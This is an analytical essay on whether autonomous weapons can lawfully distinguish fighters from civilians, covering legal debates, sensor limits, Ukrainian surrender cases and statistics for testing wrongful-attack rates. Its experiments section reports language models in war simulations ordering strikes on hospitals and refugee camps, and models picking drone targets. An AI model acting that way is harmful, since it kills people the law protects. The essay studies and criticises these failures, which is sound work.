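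Sari illustrates the argument with Harpy and the SPICE-250, whose intended targets, such as hostile radars, rarely change legal category. A rifleman can stop being a lawful target by dropping his rifle and raising his hands. The village robot would therefore have to take over much of the legal classification as well as the final confirmation, much more than either of Sari's examples does.

The ICRC starts from a different premise, that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, they must make that judgment by the time they activate the weapon. The ICRC therefore holds that an attack begins at activation, and that the commander must ensure that every strike the weapon might make is lawful, whoever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It cites the law on mines, under which several rules that normally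 govern attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine.

A commander might manage this for a weapon that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea, but it looks impossible in a village where people may surrender, faint or pick up a phone. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people wouldn't carry a significant risk of violating the law.

#### Sari's objections and how the ICRC could answer them

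In his shorter article for the Lieber Institute, Sari makes three objections. The first is that verification doesn't divide neatly into technical tasks, which the ICRC lets machines perform, and legal judgements, which it reserves for humans. When the robot compares a shape with its profile and requires a score of 0.8, it is gathering information and testing how reliable that information is, and the legal duty includes both.

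The ICRC could answer that people routinely use instruments to carry out legal duties. A soldier who checks a target through a thermal sight relies on the sight for the facts but still makes the judgement. In the ICRC's paper, the human's task is to judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. A commander with enough evidence about the machine can consider that question before activating it.

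Sari's second objection is that there is nothing to classify at activation, so the commander can't finish verifying. The ICRC could reply that a judgement about every possible target covers each one. If a commander knows that every vessel with a certain signature in a patch of sea is an enemy warship, then whichever one the weapon hits will be a lawful target. Sari would object that this still verifies only a category. But the law requires commanders to do what is feasible, and a further check would add little if no unlawful target could match. This answer works only if the commander can rule out unlawful matches. That isn't possible in the village, which is the result the ICRC wants.

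Sari's third objection is that the ICRC contradicts itself. The ICRC says in its paper that advance instructions are not enough, and that commanders must keep gathering information until they launch an attack and, where feasible, during it. It also endorses a duty to "continually validate" a target. If the attack begins at activation, this work has to continue afterwards, and Sari says that the machine must do it when a weapon selects its own targets.

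The ICRC's paper gives two replies to this. It rejects sweeping advance classification of targets but makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It also recommends building autonomous weapons so that a person can watch them, step in and switch them off. A supervisor can gather information after activation without choosing the targets. The second reply doesn't work for a robot that has lost its radio link, because no one can supervise it.

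Sari argues that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept that result, but the ICRC does not. If the answers above are right, the ICRC's position would rule out the village robot but still allow some weapons aimed at stable kinds of object.

#### What is left of the disagreement

Sari also limits what commanders may leave to the machine, though he finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification for humans. He would allow a machine to do all four steps if it could do them well enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. But if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, he thinks they must do so, other things being equal. He makes an exception when human involvement would slow an attack so much that its advantage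 disappeared. A ground robot can often wait, so while its radio link works, Sari's test would usually require an operator to look at the farmer before the robot fires.

The two sides also agree more than their language suggests. In the Lieber Institute article, Sari says that people may hand a verification task to a machine only if they can anticipate how it will perform and account for its performance afterwards. Humans would therefore have to judge the machine's likely performance before activating it, much as the ICRC demands. The remaining dispute is mainly about attacking people. Sari would accept a machine that could recognise a surrendering soldier well enough, whereas the ICRC doubts that any general profile could cover all the ways a person may come under the law's protection.

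The disagreement also affects how states read a June 2026 draft from the United Nations expert group. The draft calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a human must make the assessment or only that a human must be accountable for it. Sari thinks only the second reading is workable.

Sari seems more convincing on when verification ends, and the ICRC on what a commander needs to know before starting. On either view, the commander needs good evidence of how the robot treats people like the farmer. Without it, even an honest belief that the robot will choose lawful targets comes close to the "mere speculation" that the American manual forbids.

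### Does the law require the weapon itself to discriminate?

Critics often argue that autonomous weapons can't satisfy the principle of distinction because machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters. Wood replies that the principle governs attacks rather than weapons. A bomb can't tell people apart at all, so the law requires whoever drops it to do so. On this view, a weapon's weaknesses limit where commanders may use it but don't make it unlawful. This seems to answer the claim that all such weapons are unlawful, and the ICRC also separates weapons from their use, but Wood's argument doesn't show that any particular mission would be lawful.

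Wood goes further with an invented case in which an enemy command centre in a city contains mostly soldiers, plus five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood stipulates that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an armed autonomous drone. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably but weapons less reliably. It would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians as well, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

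Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and that the commander must choose the drone because it will kill fewer civilians. An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, while the drone aims at them. Wood answers that a drone only carries out a process and can't attack anyone, because it isn't an agent. Wood argues that the only attack is the commander's, which was directed at the command centre.

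This depends on treating the building as the target, which fits the bomb because it destroys the building. The drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time, so its targets seem to be people, and on Sari's reading of Article 57 someone has to verify each of them. It doesn't help Wood much that the drone is not an agent, because if it only applies the commander's rule, the commander has knowingly chosen a rule that makes it shoot people holding mops.

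Mistakes don't automatically break the law, though. A soldier who makes every feasible check and still shoots a cleaner may have done nothing unlawful. It is harder to say how the law treats errors that the commander expects. Wood counts the misidentified cleaners as incidental harm, which a large enough military advantage can outweigh. He says the same of an anti-tank weapon that might hit some construction machinery. In the ICRC's troop-carrier example, by contrast, the attack is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles can be expected to trigger the weapon, and no military advantage can make up for that.

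Wood's position has an advantage in the invented case, since a rule against the drone could leave the commander with the bomb, which would kill more cleaners. But the commander may have a better option, because the drone finds all the soldiers by their combat dress and the mistakes described come from its attempts to recognise weapons. If the commander could turn off weapon recognition, the drone would still kill every soldier and spare most of the cleaners. Article 57 would then require the commander to turn it off.

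Unlike the command centre, the village as a whole is not a military objective, so the commander can't say that the attack was aimed at the village and that the farmer's death was incidental. In the village, the alternative to the robot is also unlikely to be a bomb that kills all eight people. Infantry, or perhaps a remote-controlled robot, could clear the houses, and in either case a person would see the farmer before anyone fired. The commander may take the danger to the infantry into account, but remote control avoids most of that danger while the radio link holds. By Wood's own reasoning, the commander must choose one of these options over the autonomous robot if it is feasible and would kill fewer civilians.

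## Can sensors tell who may lawfully be attacked?

Sensors can record what people look like, what they carry and how they move, but whether the law protects those people may also depend on things like a medic's official duties or what someone is saying on the phone. A good enough camera and model could probably recognise that a farmer is carrying a hoe, but a sharper picture would not reveal what a person is saying on a call.

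### From an image to a score

The onboard model receives a picture as a grid of numbers, each recording the brightness or colour of one point. It combines these numbers in many layers of arithmetic. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns, such as the outline of a barrel. The model then draws a box around part of the picture and attaches a label and a confidence score.

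The score begins as a number, z, which can have any size and is larger when that part of the picture fits the label better. Many detectors turn z into a score between 0 and 1 with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the farmer's rifle score of 0.74, z is about 1.05. If a change in light raised z to 1.4, the score would pass 0.8, and even the stricter target profile would allow the shot.

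A score of 0.74 means that 74 out of 100 such shapes are rifles only if engineers have calibrated the scores, that is, compared them with known cases much like the village and adjusted them to fit.

Even a perfectly calibrated score would give only the probability that a person is holding a rifle, and the law protects some people who carry rifles. If half the people with rifles around the village are civilians guarding their animals, a man with a 74 per cent chance of holding a rifle has only a 37 per cent chance (0.74 × 0.5) of being an armed fighter. The image does not show what share of the people with rifles are civilians, so that estimate has to come from someone who knows the district.

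A detector can also give a high score to the wrong object. In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) used Grounding DINO, a detector that searches images for whatever a written prompt describes. They set the prompt to "military tank" and the minimum score to 0.6, but the detector still marked wrecked tanks, armed trucks and excavators. An excavator has tracks and a cabin that looks a little like a turret, so it resembles a tank fairly well.

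### What the robot would record in the village

The robot has to infer a person's role, conduct and sometimes intention from shapes, heat, movement, sounds and objects.

| Person | What a camera may show | What needs context | What no camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two riflemen | Uniforms, rifles, firing | Which army wears that uniform | Nothing that matters here |
| Unconscious soldier | A warm body in uniform, lying still | What happened before the robot arrived | Whether he is unconscious, asleep or pretending |
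| Soldier raising his hands | Raised hands, perhaps a rifle on the ground | How soldiers there signal surrender | Whether he means it |
| Medic | Uniform, pistol, perhaps a red cross | Whether the medic has joined the attack | The medic's official assignment |
| Farmer | A man with a long thin object | Whether there are crops to hoe | Whether he belongs to the enemy's forces |
| Caller | A person holding a phone | Whether shells follow the calls | What the caller is saying, and why |
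| Child | A small person | Distance, to rule out an adult further away | Nothing that matters here |

Uniforms help a good deal. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that in a war between uniformed armies, telling soldiers from civilians mostly means recognising clothing, which machines can already do. If the profile requires a uniform, that should protect the farmer and the child, but not the medic or the two soldiers who are out of the fight.

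Two soldiers can look the same to a sensor but differ in legal status. Umbrello and Wood (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, point out that the law protects a soldier who loses consciousness in the fighting but not one who is asleep in his barracks. On a thermal camera, both are warm bodies lying still. The robot would have better evidence if it had recorded the unconscious soldier being hit and falling, but it may arrive too late to see this.

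People who call in mortar strikes by phone are even harder to identify. Wood accepts that they can be hard to detect, and suggests treating them as civilians until there is conclusive evidence. At close range a microphone might pick up the words, but even "they've reached the bridge" could be a warning to a relative. Shells landing after each of three calls would be much better evidence than any picture of the phone, but the robot would need a record of the previous half hour to detect the pattern.

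### Two experiments with AI models

Barkley's team also tested whether a second model could catch the detector's mistakes. They recorded 55 ten-second clips from the video game Battlefield 6, simulating the view from a small attack drone, and selected the frame with the highest detector score in each clip. They then gave these frames to four vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models were small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and ran on a laptop that stood in for a drone's computer.

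| Task | Frames | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Gemma3, 4 billion | Gemma3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject vehicles that aren't tanks | 15 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Tell working vehicles from destroyed ones | 40 | 97.5% | 95% | 47.5% | 70% |
| Tell tanks from infantry fighting vehicles | 20 | 85% | 90% | 55% | 70% |

The Qwen models corrected all of the detector's mistakes about trucks and excavators. That is encouraging, and newer small models may well do better than these did in February, but a perfect score on 15 frames is compatible with a fairly high error rate. Barkley and colleagues also made sure that every clip contained a detection, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the detector would miss a tank altogether.

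More importantly for the village, they tested only vehicles, not people. The closest task to recognising a wounded soldier was telling working vehicles from destroyed ones, which was easier in one respect because a destroyed tank may be on fire or missing its turret. Even so, the larger Gemma model labelled 12 of the 20 working vehicles as destroyed. That error spares an enemy vehicle, but the opposite error with people, labelling an unconscious man as able to fight, could lead a robot to kill someone the law protects.

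The Qwen models were also slow, averaging about 6 and 11 seconds per image. In that time a rifleman could drop his weapon and raise his hands, so the robot would have to check again just before firing, probably with a faster method.

In another exercise, the models chose which of three objects an exploding drone should attack. A model first described each object from an image, then picked a target using only the descriptions. In all five scenarios, the right answer was the working tank. The larger Gemma model chose correctly in one scenario using its own descriptions, and in all five using accurate ones from a Qwen model. The smaller Gemma model chose correctly in two using its own descriptions and in none using the accurate ones, sending the drone to wrecks or trucks instead. A wrong shot can therefore come from misreading the image or from choosing badly afterwards, and a single overall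 score doesn't show which.

The instructions for this exercise also said that everything the drones had detected was hostile. The models therefore had to work out which target was most useful to attack, but not whether they could lawfully attack it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested the choices of three large language models without using images. Each model was put through 30 simulated crises, for a total of 90. In each crisis, six fictional countries, all run by the same model, took up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The possible actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

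At least one country ordered a strike on a civilian target in 16.7 per cent of the simulations with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7 per cent of those with LLaMA-3.1. Such strikes were a small share of all actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of only 3.47 per simulation, out of a possible 252 actions. All of them breached the principle of distinction, and none happened because a model failed to recognise a target, since each target was clearly labelled in the list.

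Newer models have since replaced all three, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Picking targets for a whole country also differs greatly from clearing three houses. But a robot could likewise correctly label someone as a civilian and still fire, unless something reliably makes it hold fire after applying that label. Drinkall also found that the civilian casualties expected from an average strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test asking each model a single question would have missed.

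### Recognising surrender

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) suggests that a machine could find enemy troops simply by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. In the village, the farmer probably wouldn't match this profile, provided the radar could tell a hoe from a rifle. But the man with his hands up would match it if his rifle were lying at his feet, and so would the unconscious soldier if he had fallen beside his rifle.

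Sparrow argues that even a machine that finds soldiers reliably would have more difficulty recognising surrender. It would have to recognise actions such as dropping weapons, leaving cover and raising hands. It would also have to interpret signals whose meaning depends on the circumstances, which Sparrow thinks requires identifying intentions. In 2015 Sparrow expected this to be difficult for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so the part of the argument about perception is weaker now.

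Wood rejects the part about intentions because Article 41 requires only a clear expression of surrender. Laying down a weapon and raising both hands are visible movements, and Wood says machines can recognise them reliably. Wood's evidence is thin, consisting of claims that certain South Korean defensive guns can call on people to surrender and recognise several signs of surrender. The task is also easier for a gun guarding one position than for a robot moving through houses.

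Even on Wood's reading, context still matters, because the robot has to recognise whatever a soldier does to make himself clear, and soldiers improvise.

#### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. A flying drone and a robot carrying three anti-tank mines had blown up the entrance to the Russians' dugout, and another robot was on its way. Two survivors held up a cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" in Russian, which Ukrainian forces spotted through a drone, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. The operators, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, flew a small drone down and led the men towards Ukrainian lines. Software trained to recognise surrender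 only by raised hands might have missed the sign, though a model that can read might have understood it.

In 24 Канал's *Кричали так, що було слышно далеко* (2026), the commander of a Ukrainian ground-robot platoon describes another Russian surrender, during a winter operation in which reconnaissance teams searched a settlement with help from drones and a robot armed with a machine gun. The Russians shot one of the Ukrainians, who later died. After five to seven minutes of heavy fire, the Russians shouted that they wanted to give up, and the Ukrainians took four or five prisoners. A reconnaissance team was close enough to communicate with them. A robot on its own would have had to pick out the shouting from the gunfire and then spare men who had been lawful targets moments earlier.

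In January 2026, three Russians near Lyman surrendered to the Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot that carries a machine gun and has software for detecting and tracking targets. Accounts conflict on how autonomous the robot was. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive* calls it an "autonomous combat machine". But Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, describes it as remotely operated, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that the manufacturer's AI helps operators to detect people. Most likely, an operator watching the video recognised the surrender.

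Ukraine's defence minister has said that more than 100 Russians surrendered that winter because of unmanned systems, according to the Lowy Institute. UNITED24 Media reports that in several of the documented cases, drone operators watched and directed the soldiers until ground forces could capture them. By early October, Kyiv said it had captured more than 250 Russians in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive that also used armed ground robots. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that people controlled those robots from command centres and that CNN couldn't verify the claims.

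Soldiers will evidently surrender to a machine. But because people were watching or listening, these cases provide very little evidence of whether software could have recognised the surrender on its own.

Ukraine has tried to make such surrenders more predictable. According to 404 Media, its "I Want to Live" programme used drones to help Russian soldiers surrender. Software could learn to recognise an agreed signal more easily than an improvised one made with cardboard. But the law would still protect a soldier who did not know the signal or was too badly hurt to give it, and an enemy could fake it.

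How much this matters depends partly on how long the weapon operates. Sparrow separates weapons on a "tight leash", which have little chance to act independently between release and impact, from those on a "long leash". A soldier has almost no time to surrender to a missile that lands seconds after launch. The village robot is on a long leash, since it may spend an hour among the houses, and the people it meets will have time to surrender.

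### Wounds, and being in the enemy's power

Recognising a wound isn't enough to show that a soldier is hors de combat. A man who is bleeding heavily may still be firing, and one with no visible injury may be unconscious, so even a model that detected blood perfectly would misjudge both. Checking whether the man responds to the robot or reaches for his rifle would work better, although a conscious soldier can also lie still.

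Umbrello and Wood argue that a soldier's status can depend on who is attacking him. Article 41 also protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". In their example, a column of tanks in the desert meets enemy foot soldiers who have rifles but no way to call for help. The rifles can't damage the tanks. On their reading of the article, the soldiers are arguably out of the fight, even though they are armed, healthy and haven't surrendered. If infantry were travelling with the tanks, the same soldiers would be lawful targets, because they could shoot the infantry.

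If this is right, a picture of a soldier could not settle his status, because that would depend partly on what he could harm. It might be lawful for a lightly built robot to attack the two riflemen but unlawful for an armoured one that bullets couldn't stop. The presence of the farmer and the child would probably change the answer again. Umbrello and Wood think it sensible to treat enemy fighters as still in combat while an army clears an area full of civilians the fighters could harm.

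Wood seems to have since moved away from this reading. A note in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* says that it is "arguably incorrect" to count every defenceless enemy as hors de combat, since someone who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. This view is closer to how armies behave, because they routinely attack soldiers who can't hit back. The earlier paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed reading. The paper says that no single test of hors de combat status will suit every machine and mission, and that commanders must be able to change the rules as a battle develops.

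### The case for optimism

Human soldiers can't see intentions either. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers, which is a fairer standard than perfection. A frightened young soldier entering a dark house may also mistake a hoe for a rifle, with less than a second to notice the error.

Robots could have some advantages in this comparison. Wood notes that they can combine ordinary cameras with radar, thermal imaging and microphones, and expects better sensors and software to make them better at judging wounds. Vision-language models can also analyse the whole scene. Barkley's team says they can detect, for example, that a supposed tank has no main gun. A similar model might identify the rows of cabbages around the man with the long thin object, a sign that he may be farming.

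Developers also say that robots feel neither fear nor fatigue, Shevchuk reports in *The war in Ukraine has become a testing ground for combat robots*. A robot could also hold its fire while it collected more evidence, because an army can accept losing a machine.

This would make it easier to follow Wood's rule for wars without uniforms, which is to wait until someone takes part in the fighting before attacking them. The machine would check whether a person is armed and is using the weapon in a way that makes an attack lawful, such as pointing it at friendly troops. In the village, the rule would let the machine attack the two riflemen while they were shooting. It would spare the unconscious soldier, the man with his hands up and the child. It would also spare the medic, unless the medic aimed at someone. The farmer would be safe as long as the software didn't mistake a raised hoe for an aimed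 rifle. The machine would also spare the caller, which the law permits, though the commander might regret it.

A robot doesn't need to work out everyone's legal status if it attacks only a small group whose status is fairly obvious. This is probably the optimists' best argument. But a rifleman who stops shooting and hides in the cellar no longer belongs to that group, so the house stays uncleared.

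A robot that feels no fear won't necessarily wait longer before firing, either. Engineers and commanders decide how long it waits, and they may shorten the time if infantry are following close behind and could be shot during the delay.

Waiting also helps only if the missing evidence appears. The farmer will eventually start hoeing, but the caller may stay on the phone for the whole ten minutes without doing anything that reveals who is at the other end.

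A robot could sometimes get the evidence it needs by talking to people. In July 2026 a Ukrainian regiment used a drone with a loudspeaker to persuade three Russians to surrender, and they followed the drone to Ukrainian positions, according to 24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026). An autonomous robot could likewise order someone to put down what he is holding, then record whether he obeys. If a soldier drops his rifle and lies down, that removes most of the doubt about whether he may be attacked.

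But someone who doesn't obey may have a good reason. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes operators sending a remote-controlled robot to collect a 77-year-old woman from Lyman, near where the three Russians had surrendered in January. They attached a piece of blanket with the words "grandma, sit down" so that she would know the robot was friendly. Civilians and fighters alike might well run or hide from an armed robot without such a message.

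An unconscious soldier wouldn't respond to the robot. After ten minutes of watching and calling to him, it would have detected only a warm, motionless body, just as it would if he were pretending. The safest program would treat every motionless soldier as hors de combat, and so protected from attack, but it would sometimes leave an armed enemy in a house that the robot reported as clear.

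## How much testing would show that the machine discriminates well enough?

A more cautious robot makes fewer wrongful attacks but also spares more fighters, so a test has to count both kinds of error.

A single accuracy score can hide whether a robot's mistakes were shooting civilians or sparing fighters. Suppose a test includes 95 civilians and five fighters. A robot that never fires gets 95 of the 100 people right, and so does a robot that shoots all five fighters and five of the civilians.

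Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, 2024) propose a way to test classifiers when one kind of error is worse than the other. Their example is shop software that estimates customers' ages. They set the age threshold just high enough to catch every under-18 in a test set, then measure how many adults pass without a check. In a simulation with 1,500 minors, the threshold was about 25 years, and 77 per cent of the adults passed.

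Testers could evaluate the robot in the same way, by raising the required rifle score until the robot spared every protected person in the test and then reporting what share of the fighters it still attacked. One farmer whose hoe looked unusually like a rifle could push the threshold very high, as a single outlier did in one of the age simulations. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results also makes the robot look better than it is, as Ivrissimtzis and colleagues acknowledge, so it would be safer to choose the threshold on one set of people and test it on another.

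A strict limit on errors can make a machine reject most of its correct detections. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied software that finds cars in laser scans. Their target was that, on average, no more than 1 per cent of accepted detections would be wrong. Even thresholds chosen for the conditions of the test typically kept only a third of the correct detections, or fewer, so a robot with the same trade-off would ignore at least two of every three riflemen it had correctly detected.

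### Why the mix of people matters

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a robot detects and attacks 95 per cent of fighters and has a wrongful attack rate of 2 per cent. The harm to civilians would still depend on how many civilians and fighters are in the area.

| | Mostly civilians | Mostly fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians present | 950 | 50 |
| Fighters present | 50 | 950 |
| Civilians attacked (2%) | 19 | 1 |
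| Fighters attacked (95%) | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| Civilian share of those attacked | 29% | 0.1% |

In the first place, 19 of the roughly 67 people the robot attacks are civilians. In the second, about 1 in 900 is. The robot is equally good in both. In general, if C civilians and F fighters are present, w is the wrongful attack rate and d is the share of fighters attacked, then:

civilian share of those attacked = wC / (wC + dF)

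To bring the civilian share down to 1 per cent in the first location, the wrongful attack rate would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000. A commander therefore needs an estimate of the local population as well as the robot's test results.

The share of fighters in the population, which statisticians call the base rate, is easy to overlook. Savage and Wainer (2008), in *Until Proven Guilty*, imagine a battle with insurgents who make up 10 per cent of a population. If intelligence correctly classifies 90 per cent of insurgents and 90 per cent of civilians, then out of every 100 people, nine insurgents and nine civilians are marked as insurgents. Air strikes based on it would kill equal numbers of each, a result that Savage and Wainer write surprised even them.

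Their calculation assumes that the intelligence screens everyone. They recommend using other information to narrow the group first, and an army could do something similar by sending the robot only where most civilians have left. But once the robot has shot the fighters who are easy to recognise, the people still in the houses are more likely to be wounded, surrendering or civilian, so its last attacks may be the most likely to be wrong.

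### What a faultless test can show

A robot that attacks none of the n protected people it meets in a test could still have a true wrongful attack rate, p, above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance of an error, the probability of a faultless test is (1 − p)^n, so a long faultless run is less likely when p is higher.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually look for the one that would produce a faultless test only 5 per cent of the time:

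(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 per cent upper limit. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n for large n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Independent trials without an error | Wrongful attack rate could still be as high as |
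|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

In the experiment by Barkley and colleagues, the two Qwen models' perfect score on 15 vehicle images is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 18 per cent. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact calculation requires about 2,995 faultless trials. The arithmetic is the same whatever the machine does, so Patel and Jung give this figure for car detectors and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives it for software that reads financial documents.

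A single mistake raises the required number of trials to about 4,700. Even a robot twice as good as required, with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, would have only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

The developer would then be tempted to adjust the model and try again. If 20 versions all had a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and each took its own test, about one would pass by luck. An honest report would have to include the 19 failures. Test results also apply only if the machine stays the same afterwards, which is why Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that keeps learning in use almost certainly can't go through the testing it needs.

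A large set of trials may include too few of one kind of protected person to show that the robot reliably spares them. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials involve medics, the wrongful attack rate for medics could still be as high as 9.5 per cent even if the robot makes no errors. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of the village's five kinds of protected person would take about 3,000 faultless trials of each kind, or 15,000 in all.

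Even then, the 95 per cent confidence would apply to each result separately. To have it for all five together, testers could split the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally, allowing 1 per cent for each group. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests this method, the Bonferroni correction, for software that must avoid several kinds of critical error. Using it here would raise the total to about 23,000 trials.

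#### Looking for failures on purpose

Kaur, who writes about safety tests for AI models, argues that tests are informative as long as people calculate what they can show. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 per cent. The same result barely helps to decide whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, because it reduces the odds of the higher rate only to about 77 per cent of what they were.

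When failures are rare, Kaur recommends tests that separate good machines from bad ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's examples, a skilled attacker would get a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and from a safe one 10 per cent of the time. One failed attack would then be about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer, assuming the unsafe model answers 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts harmfully.

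For the village robot, this would mean testers looking for its weaknesses, perhaps by holding a hoe at shoulder height at dusk or half hiding a white cloth behind a wall. The test has to be harder for bad machines than for good ones. A civilian actor with a perfect replica rifle might fool every machine, and the result would not show which ones were good.

This is probably the most efficient way to find a bad robot, but it wouldn't measure the wrongful attack rate, because the testers would have picked the cases for their difficulty. An army would need both kinds of test.

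### When 3,000 images count as 144

The calculations so far assume independent trials. A hundred images of the same farmer in the same field are not independent, because a robot that recognises the hoe in one will probably recognise it in the next.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) uses a correction that Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that question people in groups. The correction, called the design effect, is approximately:

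1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of images from each scene. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in the robot's results that comes from differences between scenes. Every image counts in full if ρ is 0, while all the images from one scene together count as one if ρ is 1.

Suppose testers have 3,000 images, 100 from each of 30 scenes, with a within-scene correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 99, or 20.8, so the images are equivalent to about 144 independent ones (3,000 ÷ 20.8). If the robot makes no mistakes on any of the 3,000 images, the upper limit on its wrongful attack rate is roughly 2 per cent, about 20 times as high as it would be if all the images were independent. The 2 per cent is approximate because the design effect is a correction for averages, while the zero-failure formula assumes independent trials.

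Taking more pictures of the same 30 scenes would hardly help. With this correlation, even a million pictures would be equivalent to no more than 150 independent images. Testers would need at least 600 different scenes to reach the equivalent of 3,000 independent images.

Testers normally estimate the correlation by checking whether errors cluster in certain scenes. They cannot do this if the machine makes no errors in the test, so they have to assume a value or estimate one from something else, such as how much the rifle scores vary between scenes.

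Patel and Jung show how much this matters with real recordings. One of their driving datasets had 6,019 test images, but they came from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Choosing a threshold for a 1 per cent limit needs at least 299 independent scenes. Of their 240 checks on whether the detector met a limit, 168 were conclusive when they counted images, but only five were when they counted whole recordings. Even the recordings weren't fully independent, since some shared a car, a day and the weather.

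A military test could easily have the same weakness. If an army built one mock village and filmed 20 actors there for a week, it might collect millions of images, but they would show only the same 20 people and a few hoes. For 3,000 independent trials of surrender, it would need closer to 3,000 separate surrenders, by different people in different places.

### Who knows the right answer?

Testers can count errors only if they know which people in the test were protected. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that labelled test data usually take a long time to obtain, and that existing test cases often don't match the conditions in which people will use a system. It suggests generating simulated cases as well.

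With actors or a simulation, the testers know the correct label for each person because they wrote the script. But actors surrender as scripted. Footage from a real war shows how people behave in one, but an analyst has to label it, often without knowing what happened to the people in it. The analyst can only guess whether a man who walks out of the picture with a long object was a farmer or a fighter.

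Wrong labels limit how small an error rate a test can reliably measure. Suppose 1 per cent of 3,000 people labelled as civilians are really fighters. A robot that recognised everyone perfectly would appear to make about 30 wrongful attacks and would fail badly. The opposite mistake, labelling a civilian as a fighter, is more dangerous. If the analyst and the robot both mistake a hoe for a rifle, the test counts a wrongful attack as a success. Patel and Jung faced a milder version of the labelling problem, because some of the "wrong" detections in their data may have been real cars that nobody had marked, but they did not measure how many.

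Testers would also need lawyers to label some cases. Two lawyers who knew exactly what the caller in the village had said might still disagree about whether the call was direct participation in hostilities. Testers could leave such cases out of the test, but the robot would still encounter them in the field.

### How low is low enough?

The law of armed conflict sets no acceptable rate of wrongful attacks. Safety engineers often work backwards from the harm they are prepared to tolerate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes how to derive the highest tolerable failure rate of a trained model from the safety objectives of the system it belongs to.

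The same could be done for the robot. Suppose an army would tolerate one wrongful attack in every 100 missions, and the robot meets five protected people on each. To stay within that limit, it must attack no more than 1 in 500 of the protected people it meets, and about 1,500 independent trials without an error would support the claim that it does. The calculation depends on the rate the army chooses to tolerate, and the people in the village would have no say in that choice even though they would bear the risk.

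#### The comparison with human soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has proposed a different standard, under which a machine must do better than human soldiers but doesn't have to be perfect. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, and under stress they may see what they expect to see. A robot might do better because it can risk waiting before it fires. If it would kill fewer civilians, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. On this view, an army would have to show that the machine meets the standard before using it.

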